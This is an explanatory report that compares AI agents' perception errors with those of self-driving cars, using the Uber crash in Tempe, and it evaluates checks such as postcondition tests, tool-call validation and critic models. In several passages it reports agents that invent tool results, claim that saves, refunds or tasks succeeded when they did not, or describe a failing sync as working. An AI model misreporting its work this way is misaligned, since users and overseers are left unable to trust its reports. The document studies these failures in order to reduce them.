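The software in Uber's test car classified the woman in Tempe as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. An agent that mistakes a text label for a button makes a similar error. But a remedy that works on cars will probably work on agents only if the errors have the same cause.

### What published comparisons cover

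Published comparisons of agent observation with driving perception seem to be scarce. Researchers who borrow from driving have mostly used the six levels of automation in J3016, a standard from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). The levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive in all circumstances. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) models its levels for data-analysis agents on J3016, with responsibility passing from person to software as the level rises. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the same levels for AI agents in general. Both classifications describe autonomy and responsibility, not how well a system perceives.

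*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) compares tools that turn a goal into a series of code changes, the level that Claude Code and Codex aim for, with Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but need a driver ready to take over. The comparison assumes that a coding agent can detect when it needs help, as a Level 3 car must before it can ask the driver to take over. An agent that mistakenly treats its task as finished has no reason to ask for help.

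J3016 has a term for perception, "object and event detection and response". BSI (2023), the British standards body, adapts the definition to cover detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing and carrying out a response. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the human driver still does this job, according to slides from SAE International. From Level 3 up, the system does the whole driving task, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) makes avoiding crashes part of the system's function. Many agent products in effect put the user in the position of a Level 2 driver, responsible for catching mistakes, though the user may be doing something else while the agent works.

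According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), tests of driving perception measure how far away a system detects an obstacle and whether it gets the obstacle's class, location, and size right. Most of these measures also make sense for an agent looking at a screen. Even distance has a rough equivalent, because a small icon, like a faraway car, takes up few pixels.

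*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) comes closer to a shared account. It treats a self-driving car as one case of a general agent design, in which the perception module checks new data against stored knowledge. If a pedestrian seems to be in an implausible place, the car raises a warning or discards the data. The Uber crash in Tempe shows the danger of discarding data, since the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Claude Opus 4.6 made a related mistake when a tool returned 492 and it reported 491, the answer it had expected.

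### Six pairs of errors

The ratings below are judgements about causes. A pair is rated close if the error arises in much the same way in both systems, partial if only some of the mechanism matches, and poor if the similarity is mostly superficial.

| Driving error | Nearest agent error | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Overlooked element | Close | The input contains the object or element, and the system fails to pick it out |
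| False detection | Imagined element | Partial | Both systems act on something absent, but a shadow or reflection often triggers the driving error, while an agent may supply the element from habit |
| Wrong class | Wrong control type | Close | The wrong label leads to a wrong expectation of what the object or control will do |
| Lost track | Forgotten earlier state | Poor | Tracking estimates how objects move, while an agent mostly needs a record of what it has seen and done |
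| Sensor delay | Stale screenshot | Close | The picture was right when the system captured it, and the scene has since changed |
| Faulty sensor | Silent tool error | Partial | Both return a plausible wrong reading, but a tool can also be wrong about categories and meanings, which are harder to cross-check |

The errors in the first pair are similar only when the element was in the agent's input. The table column that SeeAct never received is more like a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. SeeAct could have found the column by scrolling, though, while a car often has to wait or edge forward until it can see.

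Imagined elements are harder to control than false detections. If a car brakes for too many shadows, engineers can raise the detector's confidence threshold. A model that writes a click as text normally gives no confidence score, so engineers have no such threshold to adjust. But clicking on a back arrow that isn't there often does nothing, while sudden braking for a phantom obstacle can cause a crash.

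Wrong labels lead to wrong predictions in both systems. Uber's software predicted that an object labeled "bicycle" would follow the lane. The desktop agent computer_use_ootb confused taskbar icons with browser launchers, according to Shao and colleagues, so it mispredicted what a click would do. An agent can often try a control and look at the result, whereas a car has no harmless way to test whether the object ahead is a person.

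Lost tracks and forgotten states can look alike in a log. The Windows agent Windows-Use kept trying to type into a field that had stopped responding, as if each attempt were the first. But its earlier attempts may well have been in its context window, in which case the model gave them too little weight, whereas Uber's software had discarded the woman's earlier positions. Compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary, is a better match because it also discards information. Unlike a broken track, which leaves the software without a history, a bad summary can leave the agent with a false one.

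Agents and cars both act on information that is out of date, but the delay is much longer for agents. Xu measured 6.51 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its action. A car at 44 mph travels about 128 metres in that time, farther than the distance at which Uber's car first detected the woman. A car can also compensate for some of its delay by estimating an object's current position from its speed. An agent can rarely do this because few things on a screen move predictably, and it can't tell from one screenshot that an advertisement is about to load.

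A sensor fault is sometimes visible in the reading itself. Fog and glare change the whole image, so software has a chance of recognising them, although NHTSA found that Tesla's software often did so too late or not at all. But a table that has lost half its rows can look normal, and agents treated Kraishan's corrupted values as a problem in only 58.8% of runs. Some of those values contradict something the agent could check, as in Kraishan's example of a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity.

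### Errors with no close counterpart

The comparison is weakest when an agent invents a tool result. The software that reads a camera's images doesn't write new readings into the recording, but a language model can invent a result that then sits among real ones in its context window. Even Claude Mythos Preview invented results on some of Anthropic's missing-tool prompts.

The nearest equivalent to an invented tool result in a driving system is probably a predicted path. In Tempe, the software used a predicted path in place of evidence about where the woman was going. But it treated the path as a prediction and revised it each time it detected her in a new location. An invented tool result looks like a real observation in the agent's later steps, and it is not automatically corrected.

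The software around the model can also mistake its own output for outside input. A program called desktop-agent pressed the Escape key to close a failed dialog box. Another part of the program, which let the user stop the agent by pressing Escape, treated the keystroke as the user's and ended the run. Shao and colleagues point out that the program had no way to mark the keystroke as its own.

Assuming that an action worked is less dangerous in driving, at least for basic controls, because a car can measure whether it slows down when it brakes. Uber's car, for example, carried an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. By contrast, the web agent gemini-browser reported that it had saved a file when it had written nothing, and its software had no step to check that the file existed.

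### Exact records and unrecorded roads

Software often keeps a record, such as an order, a file or a calendar entry, that a program can compare with what the agent said. No such record exists of what is on a road, and the hand labels that engineers use to score a detector are available only long after the car has driven past.

Kraishan made this comparison by calculating the share of fields in a reference run that had the same final value in the run under test. If a booking system held eight fields and the agent got only the date wrong, the agreement would be 7/8, or 0.875, and the run would not count as recovered. To apply this measure to a street, someone would first have to decide from imperfect recordings what was there.

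Even an exact record doesn't show what the user wanted. Two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task often ended in different states, and the measure can't identify which was right. A record can also be wrong about the world outside the computer, as when a shop's database lists a parcel as delivered but the customer never received it.

The other limit is that an agent shopping for someone on a commercial site sees only what a customer sees, whereas researchers who host a test website can read its database. Looking at the order page again is a good check for an agent that receives only screenshots, but the agent would have to read the page correctly.

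Driving systems have an exact record of some things. According to the NTSB, Uber built detailed maps by driving each route manually while the sensors recorded road markings, kerbs, signs and buildings. During a test drive, the software kept matching what it detected to the map to verify the car's position. Such a map works well for fixed objects, but it can't include the people who will cross the road during a drive.

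### What repeated looks can and can't fix

A driving system observes the road many times a second, often with several sensors, while many agents observe their environment once per action through a single source. The extra observations help only to the extent that their errors have different causes.

Suppose each look at an object misses it with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent, the chance that five looks in a row all miss is $0.1^5 = 0.00001$, or one case in 100,000. Now suppose that in a fraction $c$ of cases a shared cause makes every look miss. In the remaining cases, each look misses independently with probability $q$. To keep the chance that a single look misses at 0.1, set

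$$q = \frac{0.1 - c}{1 - c}.$$

The chance that all $n$ looks miss is then

$$P_n = c + (1 - c)\,q^n,$$

which never falls below $c$, however many times the system looks.

| Cases with a shared cause | One look misses | Two looks both miss | Five looks all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A shared cause in 1% of cases makes five misses in a row about a thousand times as likely. If the shared cause is present in 5% of cases, a second look removes almost half the misses, and the next three looks remove hardly any.

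In the Tempe crash, Uber's car had one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures on the trip. Having several kinds of sensor helped the car detect the woman it hit. She becomes visible in the recording from the driving system's forward camera only about 2 seconds before the impact, but radar and lidar had both detected her more than 3 seconds before she appeared in the recording.

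Independent errors are a poor explanation for the wrong labels, even for software that is usually wrong. Suppose the software labelled her ten times a second, for 56 labels in total, and each label had an independent one-in-ten chance of being "pedestrian". The chance of never getting that label is $0.9^{56}$, or about 0.3%. The design faults that the NTSB identified, in handling people outside crosswalks and changes of label, affected every classification. More lidar units would have given more data to software with the same faults. Uber's test cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times, but the company had not corrected the design.

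A second look helps an agent most with temporary errors, such as a screenshot taken while a page is loading. It doesn't help if a database wrapper always leaves out a field. In computer_use_ootb, taking a screenshot was itself the problem, because each one closed the menu the agent had just opened.

A second source of information may not be independent of the first. If the software captures a screenshot and an accessibility tree before the page has settled, both will be out of date. The model may also combine them badly, as Qwen2.5-VL-32B did in Mo and colleagues' tests. Before the model was trained further, adding screenshots to the accessibility tree lowered its success rate.

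Some evidence suggests that looking again with the same model can still help. In RUIBench, the tests with simulated robot arms, the judge recognised 80.9% of Codex's false claims, although both used the same underlying model. Unless the judge was simply calling most episodes failures, part of the fault lay in what Codex had accumulated during the run, such as its plan and earlier claims, which a fresh judge doesn't share.

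### Braking, pausing and asking

When an automated car can't or shouldn't complete its trip, it needs to reach a state that reduces the risk of a crash, which J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) notes that the definition gives no criteria for judging whether a particular condition is acceptable. The right choice depends on the situation. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, so parking may be best if the car can still steer and brake. But the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco should have stayed where it was instead of pulling over.

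An agent usually has an easier fallback than a self-driving car, because most web pages stay the same while it asks the user a question. But some tasks are unsafe to leave half done. For example, if an agent deletes an old appointment and then pauses before creating the new one, the user has neither.

Whatever the fallback, the system must recognise that it needs one. While searching for "cakes", the web agent WebVoyager ran into a test designed to keep out automated visitors. Shao and colleagues found that its tools didn't identify the page as a barrier, so the agent kept acting until it ran out of steps. A step limit stops the agent at an arbitrary point and doesn't tell the user what went wrong. The researchers found this kind of fault in two of the 40 applications.

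Asking the user too often is also a problem. In Kraishan's runs, agents treated 26.8% of normal results as a problem. The median reference solution has seven calls. If that rate held for every call, an agent that paused each time it did this would needlessly interrupt the user about twice in a task of that length. This estimate is rough because Kraishan examined only one call per run. A needless question does much less harm than needless braking, but a user who gets many of them may start approving everything without reading.

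On the Tempe trip, the system also relied on its operator to step in both with and without a clear request. About 19 minutes before the crash, it warned her that it was switching itself off, and she took control 3 seconds later, according to the NTSB. When the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second and relied on her to step in, but it did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. One trip proves little, and by then she should have been watching the road anyway. Still, an agent that writes "I could not confirm the refund" instead of reporting success gives the user something to act on.

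### Which errors people can undo

Nobody can undo a serious crash, but people can reverse much of what agents do. They can restore an earlier version of a document, delete a draft or cancel a booking. But they usually can't recall an email after the recipient has read it, and they may not be able to recover a payment or a file that had no backup.

A car crash is obvious to the people involved, but an agent's error can go unnoticed until it is harder to reverse, for example because a cancellation deadline has passed. In one of the Claude Code incidents from July 2026, a database synchronisation had been failing for twenty days while the model described it as working.

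Reversibility also affects when extra caution is worthwhile. An agent's designers can list the actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, and make the agent look again or ask before each one. A car's designers can't make an equivalent list, because an ordinary second of driving can end in an irreversible collision, so the car has to perceive well enough all the time.

### Mandatory and voluntary reports

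NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report many US crashes in which driving automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. They must report within five days of learning that someone was killed or taken to hospital, that a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck, or that an air bag went off. For Levels 3 to 5, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and many less serious crashes go into a monthly report.

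Companies can't wait to verify an allegation before reporting it, because a media story or a customer's complaint counts as notice of a crash. Fines for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA intends to publish most of the information, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the incident. The order lasts three years from April 2025.

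NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why the agency wanted a separate rule. Its existing early-warning reports came in quarterly, covered deaths and injuries only when someone alleged a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had driving automation. The agency now treats the crash reports as a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems. In 2025, it extended companies' deadline for reporting the most serious cases from one day to five. The one-day deadline had required staff to be available at weekends, and NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days.

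Evidence about agents comes mostly from people who chose to provide it. Shao and colleagues began with bug reports that users posted on GitHub, and other researchers have used Reddit posts or sessions that developers agreed to share. Users can report only the errors they notice. Companies publish findings about their own models, but they choose which tests to run and may drop a test from the next system card, as Anthropic did with its missing-tool prompts.

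Mandatory reports have gaps too. Calculating a crash rate from them requires separate figures for the distance driven. NHTSA warns that some totals in its published charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may have reported the same one. The order also leaves out perception errors that don't lead to a crash. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars in July 2026 about cars that had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. The order would cover those incidents only if the car had hit something or contributed to a crash.

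A similar rule for agents would need a definition of an incident. NHTSA can start from a physical impact, which has a time and place and usually causes damage. An agent that misreads a page may leave only a wrong database entry, and one that falsely reports success may leave no entry. The definition would probably have to start from consequences that someone can identify afterwards, such as a payment to the wrong account or the loss of a customer's files.

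## Which checks reduce misperception, and what do they miss?

In the Gemini CLI incident, the agent listed the folder it had moved the files from, but not the folder they were supposed to end up in. It could have checked the destination with one command before the first move. Such a postcondition check is the simplest remedy for an agent that assumes its actions worked, and it doesn't require a better model.

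### Checking a folder before filling it

Suppose an agent on a Windows computer has to move a.txt, b.txt and c.txt into a new folder called `project`, one level up:

| Command | Expected result | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| `dir` | Three files, with their sizes | The agent is in the wrong folder |
| `mkdir ..\project` | No output | An error means Windows could not create the folder |
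| `dir ..\project` | An empty folder and its full path | The folder is missing, or `..` leads somewhere unexpected |
| `move *.txt ..\project\` | Three files moved | Some or all of the files are still in the old folder |
| `dir ..\project` | The same three names and sizes | A file is missing or has changed |

The third command, `dir`, matters most because it lists an empty folder only if the folder exists, while an empty reply from `mkdir` is weak evidence that the folder was created. `dir` also prints the full path, so the agent can see whether the folder is where the user wanted it.

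The last command compares names and sizes, so a damaged file of the right size would pass. Comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from each file's contents, would catch the damage. No command can show whether the user wanted these files moved.

If the model reads every reply, the three `dir` commands require three more model calls. A folder-creating tool could instead check that the folder exists and return success only if it does. This also avoids relying on the model to remember the check, which seems wise because a prompt instruction to check after each call did not raise detection in Kraishan's runs.

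There is little evidence on how much such checks help. In the RUIBench robot tests, checking individual grasps and placements barely changed the number of false completion claims, and retries did not raise task success.

### Finding missing checks in the code

Skyvern, a web-browser agent, has a helper function that performs an action on a page and immediately returns a result marked `completed=True`. It doesn't check the page afterward, so a click that did nothing produces the same result as one that worked.

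Shao and colleagues found this with MALVAGUARD, a program that reads an agent's source code without running it. MALVAGUARD looks for functions that call the model, read the interface, carry out actions or update the environment. Each rule pairs one of these operations with a check that should accompany it. If neither the function nor any helper function in the same file contains the check, MALVAGUARD reports the location and suggests the type of check to add. For skyvern, it suggested a postcondition check on the visible page.

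The researchers tested it on 20 applications outside the 40 they had used to derive the rules. It flagged 497 places in the code and grouped them into 150 suspected defects. Of these, 86 matched the 112 defects that the researchers had confirmed by hand, giving a precision of 57.3% (86/150) and a recall of 76.8% (86/112). A developer would have to read about three false alarms for every four real defects. Some of the false alarms could be real defects that did not appear in the bug reports, code changes and test runs that the researchers used as evidence.

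MALVAGUARD did best when the operation and the missing check belonged in the same piece of code. For example, it found every tool call in the wrong format and every session that ended without notifying the agent. It missed a larger share of the grounding errors and absent progress checks, because the relevant code was often spread over several files. It can't predict a test for automated visitors, because the test appears only when the agent is running.

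MALVAGUARD raises false alarms when it doesn't recognise an existing check. In skyvern, it also flagged a 0.3-second pause after the agent pressed Escape. The pause was part of a recovery routine that handed control back to the model if the next attempt failed, so no check was missing.

Shao and colleagues did not test whether agents complete more tasks once developers add the suggested checks. So far, the checker is useful for finding gaps, and a developer still has to write a check that tests the right thing.

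### Rejecting calls to tools that don't exist

Closed-world resolution treats the list of tools an agent's software offers, and the inputs each tool accepts, as complete. Before running a call, a short program checks that the tool is on the list and that the call includes every required input, adds no undeclared ones, and gives each input a value of the right type. If any test fails, the program rejects the call. The check requires no model call or training.

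In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models prompts designed to provoke invalid calls, and they produced 322 in 1,200 attempts. Such a check would reject all 322, but only because it rejects invalid calls by definition, as Iyer acknowledges. The count is also a poor guide to how often models make invalid calls in ordinary use, where users rarely try to provoke them.

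The models invented a tool three times when the model provider's software restricted calls to the listed tools and inputs, and 34 times when they wrote calls as free text for another program to interpret. Adding this check helps little if the software already rejects unknown tools, while software that guesses what the model meant can do harm. One such program accepted any name within one character of a real tool's name, and so let through about a third of the invented names in a separate test.

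The check can't catch a valid call to the wrong tool. For example, if an agent calls `delete_file` with the path it meant to give `read_file`, the call passes because both tools accept a path. In Iyer's test of calls that named one tool but used another's inputs, 61 of 400 (15%) passed. With a more realistic set of tools, which had fewer input names in common, 1.5% passed.

When an agent connects to several providers that use the same tool name, the strict version of the check also rejects otherwise valid calls that do not name the provider, even if the duplicates are harmless. Iyer's relaxed version picks a provider automatically when the providers are equally trusted, but their tools may behave differently.

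Closed-world resolution doesn't catch a model that invents a result without making a call, because the program has no call to reject. The program log is the better check for that failure.

### Adding the interface's structure to the picture

Tactile, a tool layer built by Liu and colleagues, gives desktop agents more information than a screenshot. It lists possible targets from the accessibility tree first, then adds text that it recognises in the image, and uses the image itself for areas, such as a drawing canvas, that neither source describes. If recognised text overlaps a button in the tree, Tactile can merge the two into one target. It lists each target's source, state, position and available actions.

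After the agent chooses a target, Tactile selects a way to operate it. If a button supports a native press, Tactile presses it directly instead of clicking at its coordinates. A status window covering WhatsApp's Send button would probably not intercept such a press. Tactile then observes the application again and records whenever the evidence that the action succeeded is weak.

With Tactile, Codex's success rate on a set of Mac tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about 10 points on tasks where the application described its controls well and 5.6 points on the others. Liu and colleagues do not measure the effect of the second look separately, so better targeting could account for the whole gain.

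The reported scores on 96 tasks also rose with Tactile for four agents, including Claude Code (from 33.3% to 43.8%) and Goose (from 41.7% to 43.8%). These gains are upper bounds because the "with Tactile" score for each task is the best result from three settings, one of which is the agent without Tactile, so it can never be lower than the baseline. Because agents often get different results on repeated attempts, even a useless tool would appear to help under this scoring.

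The extra information has drawbacks. While an agent was scheduling a Zoom meeting, the accessibility tree grew to 468 elements once the date picker was open. Reading the tree took less than a second each time, but shortening such a long list for the model may drop an element the agent needs later.

### A second model that checks each click

Some critics judge a proposed action before the software carries it out, but many rely too heavily on the agent's description of the action. For example, an agent may write that it is double-clicking a folder called "SpecialProjects" but give coordinates next to the folder, and the critic approves the click because the plan makes sense.

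*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes HiViG, a critic that checks proposed clicks. The method draws an X on the screenshot at the exact coordinates of the click. HiViG then identifies the element under the X, predicts what clicking it would do, and compares that with the task. If it rejects the click, it explains why, and the agent revises its action. During training, the researchers hid the agent's description in 30% of the examples so that the critic had to use the image. Without that step, success on phone tasks was 47.1% instead of 51.5%.

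HiViG also keeps a short summary of what the agent has achieved so far. Across web, phone and desktop benchmarks, the complete system raised average success from 31.0% to 38.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 41.4% to 50.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the web tasks, Lee and colleagues also tested the two parts separately:

| Version | Success, Qwen3-VL-32B (%) | Success, Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Seconds per step, Qwen3-VL-32B |
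|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 13.5 | 30.0 | 8.2 |
| Click check only | 21.4 | 35.1 | 15.2 |
| History summary only | 23.4 | 42.9 | 11.5 |
| Both | 25.3 | 45.5 | 17.4 |

In HiViG, the history summary helped more than the click check and took less time. Once the agent had the summary, adding the click check raised success by only 2 to 3 points and added about 6 seconds to each step. The click check reduces errors, but much of HiViG's gain comes from the summary, which helps the agent remember what it has done.

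The extra time can also cause misperception. HiViG runs after the software takes the screenshot, so the page has about nine more seconds to change before the click. Taking another screenshot just before clicking would reduce this risk.

A poor critic can make an agent perform worse than it would with no critic. Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate fell from 41.4% to 36.1% when it used GUI-Critic-R1, an earlier critic trained for phone interfaces.

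### Reviewing what tools return

A web service can return a success code along with the text "Service under maintenance", which an agent may mistake for an answer. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes a component called Silent Error Review that checks for such cases. After each tool call, a language model reads the user's request, the tool's response and, if available, the tool's specification, then labels the request as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished. The agent receives this label before it continues.

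In a test on database queries, the review nearly doubled the agent's average win rate across groups of queries. This rate apparently counts partial successes. The agent also needed fewer steps on average, which partly offsets the extra model calls.

The review works best when the response contains visible signs of the failure. It has much less evidence to use when a value is wrong but plausible, like the inflated bank balance. RITE's State Checker, a similar review step, raised task success only modestly.

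Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover from it. In Kraishan's runs, agents that noticed a fault recovered more often than agents that missed the same type of fault, but the link became weaker and statistically uncertain once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models. The overall recovery rates, 55.6% when agents treated a faulty result as a problem and 55.7% when they did not, don't show this link because the errors that agents noticed least were also among the easier ones to recover from.

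The toolkit includes SPARC, which checks tool calls before they run. It applies rules much like closed-world resolution, then asks a language model whether the tool suits the request and whether the input values come from the conversation. On airline tasks, SPARC raised GPT-4o's success rate from 47.0% to 48.5%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 26% to 30%, so the check seems to help more with consistency than with single attempts.

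### Why a second opinion can repeat the error

A second model that reads the incomplete revenue table from Kaynar and colleagues' example will reach the same wrong total, $32,000. It can catch a mistake in the addition, but it can't tell from the table that rows are missing.

A database query for the number of rows and their total would return $48,750. If the fault is that the tool cuts off long results, this can work even through the same connection, because the answer is a single row. It is a stronger check than rereading the table because it doesn't depend on the damaged copy. It would not help if the database itself had lost the rows.

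Two models can also misread a screen in the same way. If a model tends to report a back arrow in the corner of a phone screen even when none is there, a second copy may make the same mistake. A critic trained on another model's judgements may also inherit some of that model's errors. Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the two agents HiViG later corrected, generated HiViG's training explanations, although it was guided by real outcomes from recorded sessions. HiViG helped Gemini 3 Flash slightly more than Qwen, but that is weak evidence of shared errors because the two agents differ in many other ways.

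A fresh look by the same model can still catch errors that come from the agent's plan or earlier claims, as the RUIBench judge did. But a judge that reads the agent's whole account may be persuaded by it, which is why the judges in Advani's tests did worse than simple classifiers. False successes were rarest in telephone support, perhaps because the simulated customer could check the result.

Records of tool use are more reliable than the agent's own account. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that extract values from electronic component datasheets. The researchers planted 50 silent failures, and in half of them the agent had bypassed its tools. Scoring only the answers flagged none of the failures, while a detector that read the tool records flagged them all.

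That perfect score partly reflects the design, since the detector looked for the kinds of gaps that the planted failures left. It checked whether the agent had used its tools, but not whether it had used them on the right document. In a separate test with a decoy document, Claude accurately copied a row about a motor driver when the question was about the operating temperature of a different chip.

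The best evidence may also arrive too late. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls can reveal the true state of the environment before a planted error does damage, after it has influenced the agent, or not at all. If a refund tool falsely reports success, checking the payment database helps only if the agent does so before telling the customer that the money is on its way.

For the $686 refund in Advani's airline example, a program could search the database for a refund with the right booking number and amount, and let the agent report success only if it found one. The program wouldn't have to interpret a confident sentence or a screenshot. But someone must give it access to the database and define what counts as a correct refund. Benchmarks include such definitions, but ordinary users' requests rarely do.

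### When the screen is the only evidence

Many agents operate websites and programs whose databases they cannot query. Let $o(s)$ be the image that the screen shows when the environment is in state $s$. Suppose that a payment went through in state $s_1$ and failed in state $s_2$, but the bank's page looks the same in both:

$$o(s_1) = o(s_2).$$

A judge $f$ that sees only the image, and always gives the same answer to the same image, then has $f(o(s_1)) = f(o(s_2))$, so it must be wrong about one of the two states. Using a better model or having several models vote can't fix this.

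The agent can sometimes tell whether the payment went through by reloading the page or opening the list of recent payments. But if the bank updates that list only overnight, the agent cannot find out that evening. Paying again could charge the user twice, and stopping could leave the bill unpaid.

Other facts never appear on the screen. An email in the Sent folder shows that the mail program recorded it as sent, but not that the recipient got it. A web page may show a saved copy of data that has since changed. Liu and colleagues note that some desktop applications give no reliable sign after an action, in text, images or the accessibility tree, so an agent may be unable to tell whether the action succeeded, failed or is still in progress. They suggest that agents will need to know what to expect from each application and how long to wait, and may have to ask the user to confirm high-risk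 actions. In the payment example, the agent could tell the user that it clicked Pay once and could not confirm the payment, so the user can check with the bank before anyone tries again.
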